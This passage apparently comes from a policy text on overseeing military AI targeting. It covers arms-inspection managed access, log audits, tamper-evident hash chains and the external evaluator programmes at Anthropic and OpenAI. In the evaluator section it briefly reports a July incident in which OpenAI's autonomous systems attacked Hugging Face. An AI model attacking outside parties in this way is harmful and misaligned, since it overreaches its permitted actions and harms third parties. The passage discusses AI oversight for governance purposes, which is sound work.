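A defence department could narrow access to a targeting system the same way. An internal instruction might define the "system" as only the model, excluding the database it searches, or define "recommendations" as only the outputs that an officer approved. A statute on access should therefore define these terms and state that the overseer decides what is necessary. Frequent public reporting also helps, because the board could point to the order's effects in open hearings while the order was still in force.

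### Managed access in arms inspections

International weapons inspectors have to enter military sites whose owners have a right to hide anything unrelated to the inspection. They use managed access, in which the host controls what the inspectors see but must still help them answer their question.

The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a member state request a challenge inspection if it suspects another of cheating. The host may remove sensitive papers from offices, cover displays and equipment, log off computers, and limit laboratory tests to checking whether a listed chemical is present. It can also offer random selective access, in which inspectors choose a set number of buildings to enter. A host that gives less than full access must make "every reasonable effort to provide alternative means" of settling the concern. By 2025 no state had requested a challenge inspection, so inspectors knew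 the procedure mainly from exercises.

Much of this would work in a targeting headquarters. Staff could blank out screens showing current operations while inspectors examine past ones. Inspectors could pick 100 nominations by number from a list that hides their content, and the staff would open only those. If officials refused to show the intercept behind a nomination, they would have to offer something else, such as the intercept's date and a replay of the nomination with and without it.

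Nuclear experts have gone further and built equipment that can check a fact without revealing the data behind it. Between 1996 and 2002, the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency developed equipment to confirm that a sealed container held plutonium from weapons. The detector's detailed measurement stayed secret, and an information barrier showed only a green or red light. An inspector who couldn't see a secret sensor's data in the earlier hypothetical case of the farm building could use the same idea. Approved software would rerun the nomination inside the restricted programme and display only whether the score had passed 0.80.

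The inspector must be sure that nobody has rigged the inspection machine, and the host must be sure that it leaks nothing, so neither wants the other to be the last to handle it. A common solution is to build several identical units and let the inspectors choose at random which to use and which to take apart. Software is easier to copy than a detector. The two sides could agree on a program, record its digital fingerprint, and check the fingerprint again just before the test.

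### What overseers can find in logs

Most overseers ask for files about cases they have heard of, but log analysis can also bring up cases that nobody has reported. Inspectors search a system's automatic record of who used it, when and how for patterns that deserve a closer look. In a 2017 report, Britain's Investigatory Powers Commissioner described inspectors searching an MI5 system for every communications data request containing the word "journalist".

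Vieth and Wetzling suggest looking for sudden peaks in one person's activity, odd working hours, unusual deletions, and files that many people open. In a targeting cell, inspectors could check whether staff lowered thresholds just before a large batch of nominations or edited database entries soon after a strike.

Overseers can also check a system against their own list. To test whether an agency's filters work, Vieth and Wetzling propose that overseers search the stored data for phone numbers the filters should have removed, without telling the agency which numbers they are looking for. An overseer of targeting could similarly compile the locations of schools and clinics from public maps and recent satellite images, search the target database for them, and examine every match. Such a search might have found the school in Minab, and it would not require access to the model.

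Inspectors can work on the live system or on exported copies. The live system is more complete and shows what is happening now. With a copy, they can use their own software, and nobody can alter the entries after the export. According to Vieth and Wetzling, practitioners ideally want both.

A search rule that is too broad can flag more entries than inspectors have time to check. If a rule flagged 2% of a million log entries, and each took five minutes to check, one person would need 1,667 hours, or about ten months of full-time work. If the rule is too narrow, it may find nothing. Inspectors can tune it by checking a random sample of the entries it didn't flag.

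Poor logs are a more basic weakness. An entry that reads only "file changed" doesn't show who changed the file or how. Emil Bock Greve, who headed the secretariat of the Danish oversight board, told Vieth and Wetzling that overseers "must check the logging tools" to make sure the logs are complete and correct. Inspectors can do this by logging in, carrying out a known series of actions, and checking whether each one appears in the record.

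### Logs that reveal later edits

An administrator with enough privileges could also alter a log after the event, for example by deleting an embarrassing warning, and an ordinary log might show no trace of the change. Tamper-evident logs let an outsider detect such changes, though they don't prevent them.

Some methods of inspecting secret systems without publishing them rely on a hash function, which turns any file into a short code of fixed length. The widely used SHA-256 produces a 64-character code. Changing a single comma in the file produces a completely different code, and nobody has published a practical way to construct two files with the same code.

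In a hash chain, the software calculates the code for each entry from that entry and the code before it:

Hash of entry *n* = hash function applied to (text of entry *n* + hash of entry *n* − 1)

Suppose entry 1 records a recommendation at 02:14 to strike a warehouse, entry 2 records a warning on the officer's screen that the image is eight years old, and entry 3 records the approval at 02:16. If someone later removes the warning, the hash of entry 2 changes. The software used the original hash to calculate the hash of entry 3, so the hash of entry 3 and every later hash in the log no longer match.

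However, somebody who controls the whole log could alter an entry and recalculate every later hash. An ordinary computer would do this for a log of 650,000 entries within seconds. The targeting cell therefore has to send its latest hash to the overseer at fixed intervals, such as every hour. Inspectors can then recalculate the chain from the entries and compare the result with the hashes the overseer received. If the administrator has altered anything recorded before the last hash was sent, the two won't match.

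The overseer receives only a 64-character hash each hour, which reveals nothing useful about the operations, so a force could hand it over without clearing the recipient to read the log. Engineers should add random characters to each entry before hashing it. Otherwise, someone could guess the text of a short entry and check the guess against its hash.

A variant called a hash tree lets inspectors check one entry without seeing the others. The software combines hashes in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, until one is left. To prove that an entry belongs to a log of 650,000, the targeting cell has to supply the entry and 20 hashes, which take up 640 bytes. Browsers rely on logs of this kind to detect fraudulent website certificates. A force could use one to show an inspector the entry for a single strike and prove that it was genuine, while keeping the rest of the night's operations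 secret.

An intact hash chain can still contain false information. If an officer enters "reviewed all intelligence" without having read any, the entry will still pass the hash check. The hashes also can't detect an event that the software never recorded, or an edit made before the next deposit. A mismatch shows inspectors that the log changed, but they need a backup to learn what it contained before.

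### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

In late 2026 the two leading American AI companies let outside evaluators work inside their offices. Neither arrangement covers military use, but both had to specify what the evaluators can access, whom they can talk to, and who can remove material from their reports. A body overseeing military targeting would face the same questions.

Anthropic lets outside evaluators see unpublished material for a reason similar to the one governments give for relying on cleared overseers. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors, so it wants outsiders to see the material and report their conclusions. In October, Anthropic began giving six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, access roughly equal to that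 of its own risk assessment teams.

METR's evaluators could not see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of Anthropic's models, according to *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters report carried by NDTV. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, adds that the company may share the design after internal approval, and that the six evaluators must not share what they learn with their METR colleagues. Other evaluators get less access, and those in the lowest of three tiers carry out narrow studies and need Anthropic's approval to publish.

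OpenAI followed on 16 November. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as the four assessors. Their terms differ, and two published theirs in some detail. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the conditions for its work, and the blogger thezvi quotes Apollo's in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

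| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team and period | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks, with staff whom OpenAI approves |
| Access | Internal systems, much as for the company's risk staff | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records | A few models, selected evaluations and transcripts; OpenAI decides on further requests |
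| Who can cut the report | Anthropic can require narrow redactions but has no veto | OpenAI can request redactions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information |
| Evaluators' remedy | They can publicly question a redaction | They can explain how redactions affect the conclusions | They will publish which requests OpenAI refused, and can tell a board committee |
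| Notable limit | No customer data | Statements by employees need OpenAI's formal confirmation or independent proof | No published results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI often approves the members of the assessment teams and chooses which employees they may speak to. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but others share the criticism. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that employees "help you find your blind spots" and that no assessor can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the arrangements, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

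The rule on employees' statements would be dangerous in a military inquiry. An analyst's statement to an inspector that nobody read the warnings is valuable because the command may not confirm it. Apollo's terms soften the rule by letting Apollo disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something. An inspector general, who can take testimony under oath, shouldn't need to accept such a rule.

Inspectors need enough time as much as they need access. According to Mother Jones, the outside researchers who investigated a July incident, in which OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked the AI company Hugging Face, had two days on site at first and six in all. They had to use AI agents for much of the analysis, and the agents' work was often wrong or missing important details. Inspectors with millions of log entries to review would face the same time pressure, and they should check a sample of any AI-assisted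 findings by hand.

In earlier work at Anthropic, separate from the embedded programme, METR spent about 11 weeks studying how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. They could still publish their main conclusions, along with a table of the important evidence they could and couldn't discuss. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details would have given other developers a roadmap for going faster.

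Evaluators with private access can check an organisation's public claims. METR read both the private and public versions of a risk report Anthropic issued in August, and concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Nobody outside the company could have found this without the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR also used its access to check the company's claim that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, and agreed with it. A cleared overseer could likewise compare a defence ministry's public account of a strike with its internal report.

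The companies choose their evaluators, and all of these terms depend on the companies' consent. As recently as 5 October, both companies wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish, but Anthropic's position had softened by 8 October, according to The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. A company can tighten its terms as quickly as it relaxed them, whereas a ministry would have to persuade a legislature to change a statute.

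Embedded evaluators would learn little about targeting. METR can't see Anthropic's customer data, and developers say they can't see how the military uses their models on classified networks. An evaluator might discover that a model too readily gives the answer a leading question suggests, which would help an inspector decide what to test. But only the inspector could find out whether an officer had asked such a question.

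### What the public can be told

Norway's overseer, the EOS Committee, must publish an unclassified annual report to parliament, but the body that issued a piece of information decides whether it is secret. The committee therefore sends each service the passages about that service in advance, and the service can also point out factual errors, according to the committee's *Annual Report 2023* (2024). This catches secrets and mistakes, but it also gives a service that made an error a say in whether the public may read about it. A law based on this model should set a deadline for objections and let someone outside the service settle them.

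In Britain the prime minister can remove material from the Intelligence and Security Committee's reports if publishing it would harm the agencies' work. Each report must state whether this has happened, so readers know when something is missing. But the law sets no deadline for publication, so a prime minister can delay findings that he or she can't remove. The committee finished its report on Russian interference in 2019, and it came out in July 2020, after a general election.

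Classified annexes let overseers report details they can't publish. The Dutch CTIVD publishes a report with its conclusions and can put secret details in an annex for ministers and a small parliamentary committee. Overseers should write the public report first and put in the annex only what would cause real harm if published. They could also print a cryptographic hash of the annex in the public report. If the government declassified the annex 20 years later, anyone could use the hash to check that it hadn't been altered.

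Counts of secret operations can be informative without revealing any single one. Ashley Deeks, in Just Security, lists American precedents for regular reporting to Congress on secret work, including reports on offensive cyber operations and yearly reports on foreign intelligence surveillance. Some of the surveillance figures are public. Technology companies may also publish how many secret orders for their customers' data they receive, but only in ranges, such as 0 to 999.

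An overseer of targeting could publish how many recommendations it reviewed, how often staff rejected them, how many had inputs older than a year, and how many turned out to be wrong. If it reviewed a random sample of 500 strikes out of 13,000 and found ten on the wrong kind of site, the public would learn that the total number of such strikes was probably between about 140 and 470. An enemy would learn very little from this about where or how to hide. Weekly figures could reveal the pace of operations, so yearly totals or broad ranges would be safer. Counts also need context, since a fall in known mistakes may only mean that fewer people are looking for them.

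Refusals should be public too. A good model is Transluce's commitment to list what it asked for, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. For a military system, an entry could give the date, the type of record, the official who refused, the legal ground, and the question the overseer couldn't answer as a result. It might read: "Edit history of one target entry; refused by the defence secretary as an intelligence matter; we could not establish when anyone last observed the site." Legislators and journalists could then ask why the secretary refused, even though the entry contains no intelligence.

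Sometimes even reporting a refusal would reveal a secret, for example when it concerns a special access programme whose existence is classified. The overseer could then publish only the number of such refusals and give the details to the few legislators who already know about the programme.
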